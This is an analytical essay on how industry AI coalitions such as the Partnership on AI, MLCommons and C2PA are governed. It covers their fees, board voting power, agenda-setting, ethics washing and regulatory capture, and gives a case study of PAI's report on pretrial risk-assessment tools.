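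Joining the charity is free, but the AI Alliance expects members to contribute resources. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed six directors for the charity in August 2026. Four came from companies, although one of them, Yann LeCun, is also a professor at New York University. The other two came from MLCommons and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web data. The founding board had included a place for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, but the 2026 list does not. Anthony Annunziata of IBM chairs the charity and is the only director listed for the trade association. A separate committee of 20 member organisations, including universities and non-profits, was to oversee the Alliance's projects.

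The split has a legitimate purpose, since a trade association can lobby much more freely than a charity. But it leaves the Alliance's policy positions, which matter most to its members' profits, to the body where companies pay for their votes.

### Elected seats

MLCommons produces benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems' speed, reliability and safety. Its voting members elect the board of directors and can stand for it themselves, according to the 2024 version of MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Elections let members remove a director who has served them badly, which PAI's partners apparently cannot do.

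Voting rights at MLCommons depend more on the type of member than on the fee. According to the October 2025 version of MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a company with at least 500 full-time employees pays $90,000 a year and one with 10 to 499 pays $18,000, each plus an initiation fee equal to the annual fee. Both get a vote. A professor at a non-profit university gets a vote for free after six months as an individual member. A charity or government agency generally pays as much as a company of its size but gets no vote.

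A well-established human-rights organisation with 600 employees would thus pay $180,000 in its first year for a membership without a vote. Few such organisations would accept that, and they may not need to, because MLCommons lets non-members join its working group on AI risk and reliability, probably the one that would interest them most. There they could debate a safety test, but they would have no say in who runs MLCommons.

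Academics might do better, because they join as individuals and several from one university could each hold a vote. It is unclear whether they could outvote the companies, because the membership terms do not specify the number of voting academics or directors, or whether all votes have equal weight. An election also matters less when few seats are at stake. Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, have only one seat.

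### Parity and how the designs compare

A parity rule guarantees seats to non-company members regardless of what they pay or how many companies join. PAI is the only one of these AI bodies with one, but the Global Network Initiative and the Forest Stewardship Council, two older coalitions in other industries, also balance companies against other groups. The rationale is that both sides are more likely to trust a decision that neither could have forced through alone. But the two sides can deadlock, or agree only on something vague. C2PA's agreement also mentions "balance" as a principle for making decisions, but it does not set aside any seats to achieve it.

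The fees below are annual where the coalition specifies a period. The last column lists points missing from each coalition's membership terms or governance summary.

| Coalition | Design | Fees | Who votes on the board | Universities and charities | Technical decisions | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (Sept 2026) | Companies only | Member firms pay | Member firms | No membership unless they develop frontier models | Member firms and staff | Fees, majority needed |
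| Agentic AI Foundation (Oct 2026) | Seats tied to fees, one elected | $5,000 to $350,000; associates free | Eight Platinum members, one Gold representative | Free, no vote | Platinum members admit projects; each project has its own rules | Majority needed |
| C2PA (fees Oct 2025, seats Nov 2026) | Seats tied to fees, by invitation | $35,000, $5,000 or free | 11 Steering members | Depends on level; free level has no vote | Working groups draft, Steering Committee approves | How it chooses whom to invite |
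| CoSAI (Aug 2026) | Seats tied to fees, equal votes | $1,300 to $70,000 | Each paying member | Universities get a vote for $1,300 | Governing board | Majority needed |
| AI Alliance (July and Aug 2026) | Association: seats tied to fees. Charity: mixed board | Association charges; charity free | Directors of each body | Two of six charity directors; few rights in the association | Project leaders, with a mixed committee overseeing them | Fees, how it chooses directors |
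| MLCommons (Oct 2025) | Elected seats | $18,000 or $90,000, plus initiation fee; academics free | Directors whom voting members elect | Academics vote, charities do not | Working groups | Number of seats, weight of votes |
| Partnership on AI (2025) | Parity | Companies give yearly; no charge listed for non-profits | Nine company directors, nine others | Half the seats | Staff, with partners contributing | Majority, quorum, tie-break |

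The comparison is a little unfair to some of these bodies because they do different jobs. Companies can reasonably decide among themselves how software should store a file's editing history. PAI advises on companies' responsibilities to the public, so it has a greater need to show that companies did not write the advice alone.

### Votes on paper and influence in practice

Under the rules, non-company members have no seats on the boards of the Frontier Model Forum or the Agentic AI Foundation, so they can neither pass nor block anything there. If a full PAI board of 18 held a vote, the nine non-company directors could together defeat any motion, as long as nobody else has a vote.

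But votes may be rare, because C2PA calls one only when it cannot reach consensus. The Joint Development Foundation's 2025 text defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition", as judged by the chair. A persistent engineer from a small charity could therefore change a draft without winning a vote, though the chair could also decide that the engineer's objections no longer counted as sustained. It is unclear from the agreement which happens more often.

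Under the same text, members also keep their vote only if they have recently taken part, for example by attending one meeting in the past three months. This is easier than the earlier requirement to attend half of the last four meetings, but it still favours members with staff to spare, such as Sony, which can assign someone to standards work full time, over a human-rights group that may have one technologist for everything.

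C2PA's rules also make it hard for outsiders to study influence. Members may not publicly disclose unpublished information from its meetings without approval from the Steering Committee or the working group. If WITNESS lost an argument over protecting people who film abuses, it would need that approval to publish what the companies had said. The right to appeal has also narrowed. The earlier agreement allowed written appeals against the Steering Committee's decisions. Under the later text, only Steering members can appeal, and only over procedural errors.

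An equal vote gives a member little influence over subjects that the founders have excluded. CoSAI's (2024) charter leaves out bias, misinformation and hateful content. That may be right for a security project, but it means that a civil-rights group could join CoSAI, hold the same vote as Google, and still be unable to put discrimination by AI systems on the agenda unless the board first agreed to widen the charter.

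## What theory predicts about votes, money and agendas

Under a parity rule, the influence each side gets from its equal share of votes depends on how the directors behave. The calculations below assume a board of 18 directors, nine from companies and nine from elsewhere, where everyone attends and a motion needs ten votes. The full board of the Partnership on AI (PAI) has the same split, but its voting rules may differ, so the results are only illustrative.

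### Nine votes against nine

Company directors hold nine votes on the board and the other directors hold nine, so either group can defeat any motion if all its members vote against it.

Now suppose that the company directors always vote as a bloc and need one more vote to pass a motion. Let p be the probability that any one of the nine other directors agrees with them, and assume that these nine decide independently. Each refuses with probability 1 − p, so all nine refuse with probability (1 − p)^9, and the motion passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^9.

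The motion's chance of passing is 61% at p = 0.1 and 87% at p = 0.2, even though at p = 0.2 fewer than two of the nine non-company directors would support it on average.

Stricter voting rules change this a great deal. If a motion needs twelve votes, the bloc has to persuade three of the other directors. Under a double majority, it has to persuade five of the nine. The table shows how often the companies' motion would pass:

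| Chance that each non-company director agrees | Ten of 18 votes | Twelve of 18 votes | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 87% | 26% | 2% |
| 30% | 96% | 54% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% | 50% |

Assuming that directors vote independently probably makes the ten-vote rule look worse than it is. Directors from a university and a civil-liberties group may talk before a meeting and reach the same view. If all nine always voted the same way, the companies' motion would pass only 20% of the time at p = 0.2. But p is not fixed, because the companies can redraft a motion until one more director accepts it. And if the board fills its own vacancies, as PAI's does, a bloc with one ally could gradually appoint directors who agree with it more often.

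A double majority also makes deadlock more likely. A coalition that cannot agree publishes nothing, which may suit some companies.

### How often one vote decides the result

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's choice decides whether a motion passes. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' votes in which that choice changes the result. Every combination counts equally, as if the other voters were tossing coins.

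The company bloc is treated as a single voter with nine votes. The other nine directors can vote in 2^9, or 512, ways. In 511 of these, at least one director votes yes, so the motion passes if the bloc supports it and fails otherwise. When all nine vote no, the motion fails whatever the bloc does. The bloc's index is therefore 511/512, or 99.8%.

A non-company director, say from a university, faces the bloc and eight colleagues, who can also vote in 512 ways. The university director's vote changes the result only when the bloc votes yes and all eight colleagues vote no, which is one case in 512, or 0.2%. Without a bloc, each of the 18 directors would have decided the result whenever exactly nine of the other 17 voted yes, which happens in 18.5% of cases.

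If the other nine also vote as a bloc, there are in effect two voters, and each decides the result whenever the other votes yes, so the two sides are equal at 50%. Each side has the same number of seats in all of these cases, so the differences come entirely from how consistently its members vote together.

A smaller bloc can also be powerful. PAI's original board had twelve directors, six of them from the founding companies. If those six had voted as a bloc and the others separately, with seven votes needed, the bloc would have decided the result 98% of the time. On a board of 18, with ten votes needed, the same bloc would still have decided it 91% of the time. Its share of the seats would have fallen from a half to a third, but its power would have fallen much less.

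The same method shows why directors might want to form blocs. *Voting power and voting blocs*, a study that applies the index to an imaginary body of 100 members, calculates the power of individual members inside a bloc and considers their incentives to move between blocs. For the board of 18, suppose that each bloc settles its position by an internal majority vote. A member then decides the result only if the member's vote settles the bloc's position and the bloc's position settles the motion:

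| Situation | Each company director | Each other director |
|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Only the companies form a bloc | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| Both sides form blocs | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Double majority, with or without blocs | 13.7% | 13.7% |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by forming a bloc, whatever the other does, but if both do, every director has less influence than if neither had. A double majority removes the incentive to form blocs, because it gives non-company directors the protection of a bloc without requiring them to organise one.

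These percentages are not shares of a fixed amount of power. In the first example, the percentages for the bloc and the nine other directors add up to slightly more than 100%. *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005) recounts how scholars invented the concept of voting power several times and confused influence over a result with a share of a prize.

A more basic objection is that directors do not vote at random. *A priori voting power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) discusses the charge that an index is worthless if it ignores voters' actual opinions. The charge is fair when the aim is to predict a particular vote at PAI, and an estimate of p would then be more useful. But someone choosing bylaws does not know what directors will vote on in ten years, so it makes sense to compare rules without assuming particular opinions.

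### Whether rival companies vote together

The companies' advantage shrinks quickly if some of them defect. At p = 0.2, a motion backed by all nine company directors passes 87% of the time. If one company votes against it, the rest need two outside votes and succeed 56% of the time. With two defectors the figure is 26%, and with three it is 9%. A single company willing to oppose its rivals may therefore protect the public more than an extra charity on the board would.

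Technology companies often have reasons to oppose each other. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. According to The Intercept, Amazon sued in 2019 over a $10 billion Pentagon contract that Microsoft had won. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) point out in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that Google has dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, Google's rival, funded the group. None of this evidence comes from votes on a coalition's board, where companies may be more polite to each other.

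Companies are most likely to unite when a proposal would cost all of them money. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the facial recognition market in 2019, so each had a reason to resist a recommendation against selling the technology to the police. None of PAI's major firms sold the risk scores that courts use in bail decisions, as Ochigame notes in The Intercept, so they could more easily accept criticism of those scores. Guidance against targeted advertising would divide them, since it would cost Meta far more than Apple. Capital One, a bank with a seat on PAI's board, might welcome strict rules for the developers whose AI it buys.

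Treating the nine as a bloc is therefore reasonable for a vote on whether the industry should accept a ban, but not for a vote on which companies should bear a new cost. Averaging all of a board's votes would hide this difference, especially if most of them concerned routine business.

### Who writes the proposal

Voting power matters only for proposals that reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that political scientists who study only decisions overlook what they called nondecision-making, the use of a community's values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues.

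One of their examples is Springdale, a small town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because rural values dominated the town, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled every issue unanimously. Nobody ever had to vote them down. A coalition that works by consensus could have the same problem. Consensus is supposed to protect minorities, but a charity that expects one company to object may never propose a ban.

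Critics of the idea object that nobody can observe something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz reply that researchers can still observe the grievance and the customs that keep it off the agenda. In PAI's case, a researcher could ask former partners what they had wanted to propose and why they did not. Some would no doubt overrate their abandoned ideas, but e-mails from the time could help check their memories.

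They also discuss the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term they take from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If an American president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, a perfect record of success doesn't prove the president has power over Congress. Similarly, if PAI's directors approved every project the staff put forward, the minutes could look the same whether the directors trusted the staff or the staff left out whatever the directors would reject.

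The tobacco industry's research funding is a documented case of using money to avoid a subject. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies promised to cooperate with those protecting public health and created a body to fund independent research, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the Council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, and distinguished scientists advised it. But Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and that the people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Much of the funded science was good, so checking its quality would not have exposed the problem, which eventually came out through litigation. Nothing comparable has come out about an AI coalition,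 and PAI, unlike the Council, has critics of the industry on its board.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled agenda-setting mathematically. One person, the setter, makes a proposal, and voters can only accept it or keep a fixed fallback. The setter's influence depends on how bad that fallback is for the voters.

Suppose a board is deciding how strict some guidance should be, on a scale from 0 (no guidance) to 10. The director with the deciding vote prefers 6 and always votes for the option closer to 6. The agenda setter prefers 1. If the coalition has no guidance yet, the fallback is 0, so the setter can propose 1 and win, because 1 is closer to 6. But if the coalition already has guidance at level 5, the same director, with the same views and vote, will reject anything weaker, so the setter can do no better than leave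 it at 5.

If negotiations over voluntary AI guidance fail, companies can often carry on as before. A company that can accept this outcome has less to lose than an advocacy group that wants a product changed, so the group may accept weak wording rather than get nothing. Binding law could strengthen the group's position. If the law already requires companies to label AI-generated images, for example, the group gains little from a vague promise to label them and can hold out for more.

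In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used Oregon school budgets to test how much the fallback matters. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed local spending was often left with very little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. This made it much harder for districts to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The Oregon result shows that the mechanism works outside the model, although a school election is very different from a coalition's board meeting.

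A setter who can make several proposals in a row may not need a bad fallback. Suppose a chair proposes how to divide $90 among the projects of three voting members and the chair's own project. Each member starts with $30 and the chair with nothing. The chair first proposes taking all of the third member's money, giving the first two members $1 more each and keeping $28. Those two approve it if they look only at their immediate gain. The chair then proposes taking all of the first member's money and giving $1 each to the second and third, who approve for the same reason. After one more proposal of this kind, also approved by a majority, the chair has $87.

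*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in its model, the agenda setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though voters anticipate later proposals and she cannot make binding promises about them. The proof requires a single setter with sole control of proposals and a condition on voters' preferences that holds for problems such as dividing money. PAI's partners can contribute text, so the result is at most a warning about processes in which one group writes every draft.

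At PAI, the staff come closest to being the agenda setter, so the theory gives some reason to look at the chief executive and her staff before the directors. If the staff set the agenda, it matters whom they need to please.

### Money, staff time and good names

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that members disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave can make a complaint more effective. When members leave an AI coalition, it loses the money that companies contributed and the credibility that charities gave it.

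According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat gives power to the person who makes it only if the person threatened knows what is wanted, sees the penalty as a real loss, cares more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believes the threat is serious. Suppose a coalition has an income of $8 million a year, half of it from companies. If 20 companies each pay $200,000, losing one would take away 2.5% of its income, and the chief executive can probably afford to refuse that company's demands. If one company instead pays $1.5 million, losing it would take away 19%, and refusing could mean dismissing staff. Companies provide half the income in both cases, so dependence on individual donors is a better measure of the danger than the total corporate share.

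A donor does not have to threaten openly to withdraw its money if the staff can guess what would offend it. Bachrach and Baratz also distinguish power from force, since someone who has to carry out a threat has failed to get compliance. So if no company has ever withdrawn money from a coalition, that coalition could be completely independent or completely obedient.

Funders sometimes withdraw after criticism. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. They also discuss the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI centre that received about a third of its funding from industry and said little about its funders' ethical problems. They concede that the funding may not explain why it said little, so the Vector case is weak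 evidence.

Staff time gives companies a less dramatic advantage. Suppose a coalition runs five working groups, and each requires four hours a week for meetings, reading and comments. Taking a full part in all five would take 20 hours a week, or half of a full-time job. That is 1% of staff time for a company with 50 policy employees, but a charity with three would have to give up a sixth of its capacity or choose which groups to miss. Technology companies do recruit large policy teams, according to research cited in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Members who attend every meeting can make dozens of small changes to a draft that each seem too minor to dispute.

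Companies also know more about their own products. If an engineer tells a working group that a safeguard would not work, a charity in the group may be unable to check, because companies treat their systems as trade secrets. The engineer may well be right, and without the engineer's knowledge the group might recommend something useless. Paying charities for their time would help them attend but would not give them access to the systems.

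A coalition's respectable members are valuable to companies even if they never win an argument. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, tobacco lawyers showed the jury a list of universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a more recent case in which Google sponsored a conference to influence policymakers on competition law and invited a "token Google critic" to give it some balance. The critic could serve that purpose just by attending, however good their speech was.

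This dependence on reputable members gives non-company members some power too. PAI would find it difficult to present itself as a partnership with civil society if ten well-known groups resigned at once. A single resignation would do less damage because the other groups would still be members. As with board votes, non-company members have to act together. Resigning also carries a risk, because Hirschman warned that the members who care most about quality may leave first, which removes the people most likely to complain. Access Now's resignation from PAI, for example, might have relieved a company that found the group tiresome.

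### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

The ethics-washing argument is about a coalition's effect on law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that policymakers who cannot or will not regulate turn to ethics as the easy option, and ethics becomes the new "industry self-regulation". At one conference he describes, a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for a scandal in which 1.6 million people's health data had been shared without a legal basis.

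Wagner blames the European Commission as well as companies. In 2018 the Commission planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it did not simply apply those rights to digital technology. People can go to court over a right, but not over a company's breach of an ethical guideline. He also worries about "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose among many sets of principles.

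Wagner would take an ethics initiative seriously only if it met at least six conditions:

- It involves all relevant outsiders early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- It explains openly how and why it made its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict.

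PAI does fairly well on outside participation but worse on independent oversight, because its SAIGE Council can only advise. Wagner's six conditions are useful because they do not require guessing a company's motives. However, they concern process, so a coalition could meet all of them without changing any products.

Ochigame, writing in The Intercept, makes the stronger claim that companies promoted ethics to avoid restrictive laws. The argument relies partly on timing. In 2018, journalists and activists exposed Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police and IBM's secret work with the New York police. That year Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM published ethical principles, responsible practices or tools for detecting bias. In 2019, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require measures such as tests for bias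 in facial recognition, while activists elsewhere were winning bans.

The timing fits Ochigame's claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies responded to criticism because some of it was justified. The claim is harder to reconcile with the facial recognition bans that San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed in 2019, when corporate talk of ethics was at its height. That talk did not prevent restrictive laws in those cities, though it may have delayed them elsewhere. To show that it did, a researcher would need evidence that particular legislators weakened or dropped a bill because they trusted voluntary guidance.

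A company can also have a selfish reason to support valuable work. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that managers at Microsoft encouraged her research on fairness because the company wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame accepts that Dwork's intentions were honest but still thinks corporations captured her ideas. The managers' motive alone does not show whether the research helped the people who saw the advertisements.

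Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that technology companies increasingly use ethics to support self-regulation. But she warns that some critics have turned to "ethics bashing", in which they dismiss moral philosophy itself. She argues that they mistakenly treat ethics as a public-relations strategy, see philosophy as an alternative to political organising, and regard it as ivory-tower theorising about practical problems.

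For Bietti, ethics is a way of asking which policies are justified, and it does not favour a company's ethics board over a law. Critics who call ethics only a cover for business need it too. If they want to ban police use of facial recognition because it threatens privacy or treats people unfairly, they are making a moral argument, which is harder to make after dismissing ethics.

Bietti's reply is a convincing defence of moral philosophy, but not of any particular coalition. One can accept everything she says and still think that PAI's main effect is to delay legislation. Her argument does rule out condemning a body merely because its documents contain the word "ethics", so critics still have to show what the body did.

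### What research on capture can prove

The theory of capture originally concerned government regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". AI fits all three conditions that, according to the paper, make capture more likely: technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

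Capture theory fits a coalition like PAI less well than it fits a regulator. A food-safety agency starts out as a public body, and an industry may later win it over. Companies created PAI, so the question is whether it ever became independent of them. A coalition also has no legal powers to capture, so its value to companies would lie in its influence on governments, which have those powers.

Birhane and colleagues have produced one of the most detailed taxonomies of how AI companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and combined their notes with earlier research on capture to develop a set of categories. They revised the categories as they applied them to 100 news articles. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence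 over knowledge and public debate.

The study drew 25 of its articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected. Its other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

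The two researchers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. An exact match is hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, and the researchers corrected simple mistakes through discussion. Even so, another team using the same categories might well get a total quite different from 249.

The choice of articles also affects the counts. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The higher figure is not surprising, because the experts' collection was chosen to cover regulation and capture. Reporters can also cover a chief executive's speech more easily than a private meeting, which may help explain why influence over public debate was among the most common categories.

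Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot show its effect on regulation. They nevertheless conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat corporate power as an emergency. The taxonomy supports the claim about breadth because it documents many different tactics, but showing depth would require evidence that the tactics changed laws or their enforcement, which the taxonomy does not provide.

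Two of the mechanisms relate closely to the dispute over AI coalitions. One is standard-setting in consortia "without the involvement of other relevant stakeholders", which describes a companies-only body better than it describes PAI. The other is ethics washing, which in this taxonomy also covers companies that undermine the principles they claim to guard.

Abdalla and Abdalla had earlier tried to measure the industry's financial ties to academia by examining the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received grants or awards from one of 14 large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such funding. When they also counted past employment and support during graduate study or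 postdoctoral work, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

These percentages leave out professors whose funding was unknown. Direct funding was unknown for 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the true share with direct funding lies anywhere between 39% and 71%, provided that the published CVs are complete. The four universities are also among the richest and most prominent in the field, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

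Professors working on AI in general had direct industry funding at the same rate as the ethics researchers, 58%, so the grants do not show that companies singled out ethics researchers. Companies may fund a lot of AI research, some of it by people who also write about ethics. A professor who hopes for another grant could still avoid offending the funder, and Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this can happen without anyone intending it. They do not claim to prove that technology companies set out to influence academics. Courts forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions, but no similar litigation has opened the technology companies' files on academic funding.

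Abdalla and Abdalla also describe PAI as a partnership in which "industry interests prevail over public interest". They base this on the internal e-mail that The Intercept published and Access Now's resignation statement. Their paper therefore adds no independent evidence against PAI, and later authors who cite it for this point are relying on the same two accounts.

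## What insiders report and what happened to particular proposals

Much of the published criticism of the Partnership on AI (PAI) draws on two accounts by participants. One is by Rodrigo Ochigame, who was at the MIT Media Lab when PAI prepared a statement on a California bail law. The other is an open letter in which the digital-rights group Access Now gave its reasons for resigning. Readers can check parts of both accounts against PAI's own publications on the same subjects.

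### The statement on California's bail law

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 to abolish cash bail, the system in which people pay for their release before trial. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), every county would instead have to use a risk-assessment tool to label each arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing a court date or committing another crime that endangered the public. Most of these tools are simple statistical models that score defendants by comparing facts about them, such as age and criminal record, with the records of earlier defendants.

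The Judicial Council of California invited public comments in *Criminal Procedure* on two draft rules about how courts should use the scores. According to Ochigame's article in The Intercept, PAI's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a joint statement to the council because they believed there was "room to impact this legislation". S.B. 10 had already passed, so in practice the statement could influence only the rules.

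Ochigame and three colleagues, whose research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, objected in December. The tools learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which partly reflect whom the police choose to stop, and the researchers did not believe that technical adjustments could make the results fair. One of them wrote in an internal e-mail that PAI's draft seemed to "validate" risk assessment by presenting its problems as technical ones that better data could solve. Another called the draft "weak" and feared it would help legitimise the software. Ochigame urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave PAI publicly and form a rival alliance.

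PAI's staff did change the text. Ochigame reports that the final version acknowledged many experts' view that detaining people on their scores alone, without an individual hearing, could never be just. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", and the Californian documents support that description. Writing on behalf of several civil-rights groups, Koepke pointed out in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the draft rule already directed courts not to detain anyone solely because of a score, except where S.B. 10 itself required it. Koepke added that the foundation behind one of the most popular tools already wanted courts to hold a hearing before detaining anyone. PAI's new sentence therefore added little to what the rule-makers and a leading toolmaker had already accepted.

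Ito agreed with his researchers, at least in private. In his message to the hedge-fund manager David Siegel, he wrote of PAI that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that do not seem to work, citing bail scores as an example. In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, and they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had started with nobler intentions. The Media Lab still stayed in PAI. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

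The e-mails are better evidence than memories written a year later, because they record private reactions to the draft at the time. But Ochigame chose the extracts and, as the article discloses, had volunteered for Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the tools. The draft is not public, and the messages don't show who watered anything down. Ito's "they" could mean company members, PAI's staff or dozens of organisations compromising to agree on a text.

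Some PAI members took their objections directly to the council. Human Rights Watch (2018) complained that the draft rules offered "no meaningful safeguards against abuse" of the tools, and the EFF also filed comments. Being PAI partners evidently did not stop them from criticising the tools under their own names.

### The report PAI published

On 26 April 2019 PAI published a long report on these tools, its first research report according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The passages that Ochigame quotes from the final statement appear almost word for word in PAI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). No separate letter from PAI to the Judicial Council seems to be public, so the planned statement probably grew into the report. PAI wrote that S.B. 10 had prompted the work, which then expanded to cover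 the whole country.

Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* is much more critical than one would guess from Ochigame's account. It sets ten minimum requirements, and PAI did not believe any existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts PAI consulted thought the tools were not ready to help courts detain people without an individual hearing.

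One requirement is that the data measure what the tool is supposed to predict. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the available records mostly show arrests. Police arrest Black Americans for possessing marijuana much more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates. The predictions of a tool trained on arrests therefore partly reflect how police behave. To correct this, developers would need a second source of data, such as surveys of crime victims, and a way to check that the correction had worked. PAI knew of no tool whose developers had done this.

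Other requirements concern how judges read the scores. A judge who sees someone in the highest of five risk levels might assume a risk above 80%. In one study that PAI cites, only 35% of the defendants at that level missed court or were rearrested before trial. PAI also wanted tools to show the uncertainty in their estimates, because a 60% risk with a plausible range of 55% to 65% should be read differently from one with a range of 30% to 90%.

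PAI said governments could either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until the problems were fixed, or try to improve the tools, which would require a major effort to collect data. PAI accepted that courts might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically.

These recommendations fall between the draft rule and the demands of the strongest opponents. A grassroots coalition that included Black Lives Matter and Critical Resistance argued that software should not decide anyone's freedom. The groups that Koepke represented preferred that courts not use the tools before trial at all, but proposed limits in case courts did.

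| Text or group | Position on risk scores before trial |
|---|---|
| California's draft rule, 2018 | Courts give the score "significant weight", but it is generally not enough on its own to detain someone |
| PAI's draft, as the Media Lab researchers described it | The problems are technical, and better data could solve them |
| PAI's report, 2019 | Stop using scores to detain people until the tools meet ten requirements, or work to improve them; never detain on a score alone |
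| Koepke and allied groups, 2018 | Preferably no use; at most, use scores to speed up release and to offer support or supervision |
| Grassroots coalition | No use |

PAI's final position was close to Koepke's fallback. The main difference is that Koepke wanted no score to count towards detention, while PAI's second option would still let courts weigh an improved score at a hearing. In PAI's press release, Koepke, who worked at the civil-rights and technology group Upturn, praised the report for showing "just how far we are from being ready" to use the tools responsibly. The release also quotes a Microsoft researcher, who spoke more blandly about the need for guidelines.

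PAI also accepted an argument against the tools, which is that a slightly biased tool can look like progress when compared with a very biased judge. It advised governments to compare the tools with other possible reforms wherever they could. Koepke cited one such reform, texting defendants about their court dates, as a way to get more of them to turn up.

However, one of the toolmakers also liked the report. Arnold Ventures is the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment, a leading pretrial tool. Four days after the report came out, Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) endorsed its principles and called the recommendations "an important step forward". Arnold Ventures is unlikely to have been so pleased if it expected courts to drop its tool. It could treat the ten requirements as a list of improvements to make, which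 is close to what the Media Lab researchers had feared.

The report weakens the charge that PAI merely made the tools respectable, but it doesn't show whether PAI watered down its critics' contributions. The staff may have toughened the text because of the objections from MIT, in which case the researchers had more influence than they thought when they asked Ito to leave. Or the draft may have been tougher all along than the quoted e-mails suggest. Only the successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, could show which is true. Between 30 and 40 partners contributed suggestions or wrote parts of the report, but Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, declined to tell VentureBeat which ones.

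### Whether the criticism cost the companies anything

Ochigame argues that PAI could easily make its concession because none of its major member firms sold bail software. The available facts about the market fit this. The Public Safety Assessment comes from a philanthropy, and COMPAS, which journalists had shown to treat Black and white defendants differently, came from Northpointe, which was not a founder of PAI. Ochigame had only one sentence in mind, but the argument also applies to PAI's advice to stop using the tools, which cost its founders nothing.

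But if the companies had nothing to lose, it is hard to see why they would have weakened the draft, which is a difficulty for the rest of Ochigame's argument. They may have feared that a coalition which rejected one algorithm outright might go on to reject another that its members do sell. Ochigame's broader claim that companies prefer technical adjustments to bans fits this explanation, but none of the quoted messages shows a company objecting to the bail statement for that reason. PAI's staff may simply have written a cautious first draft.

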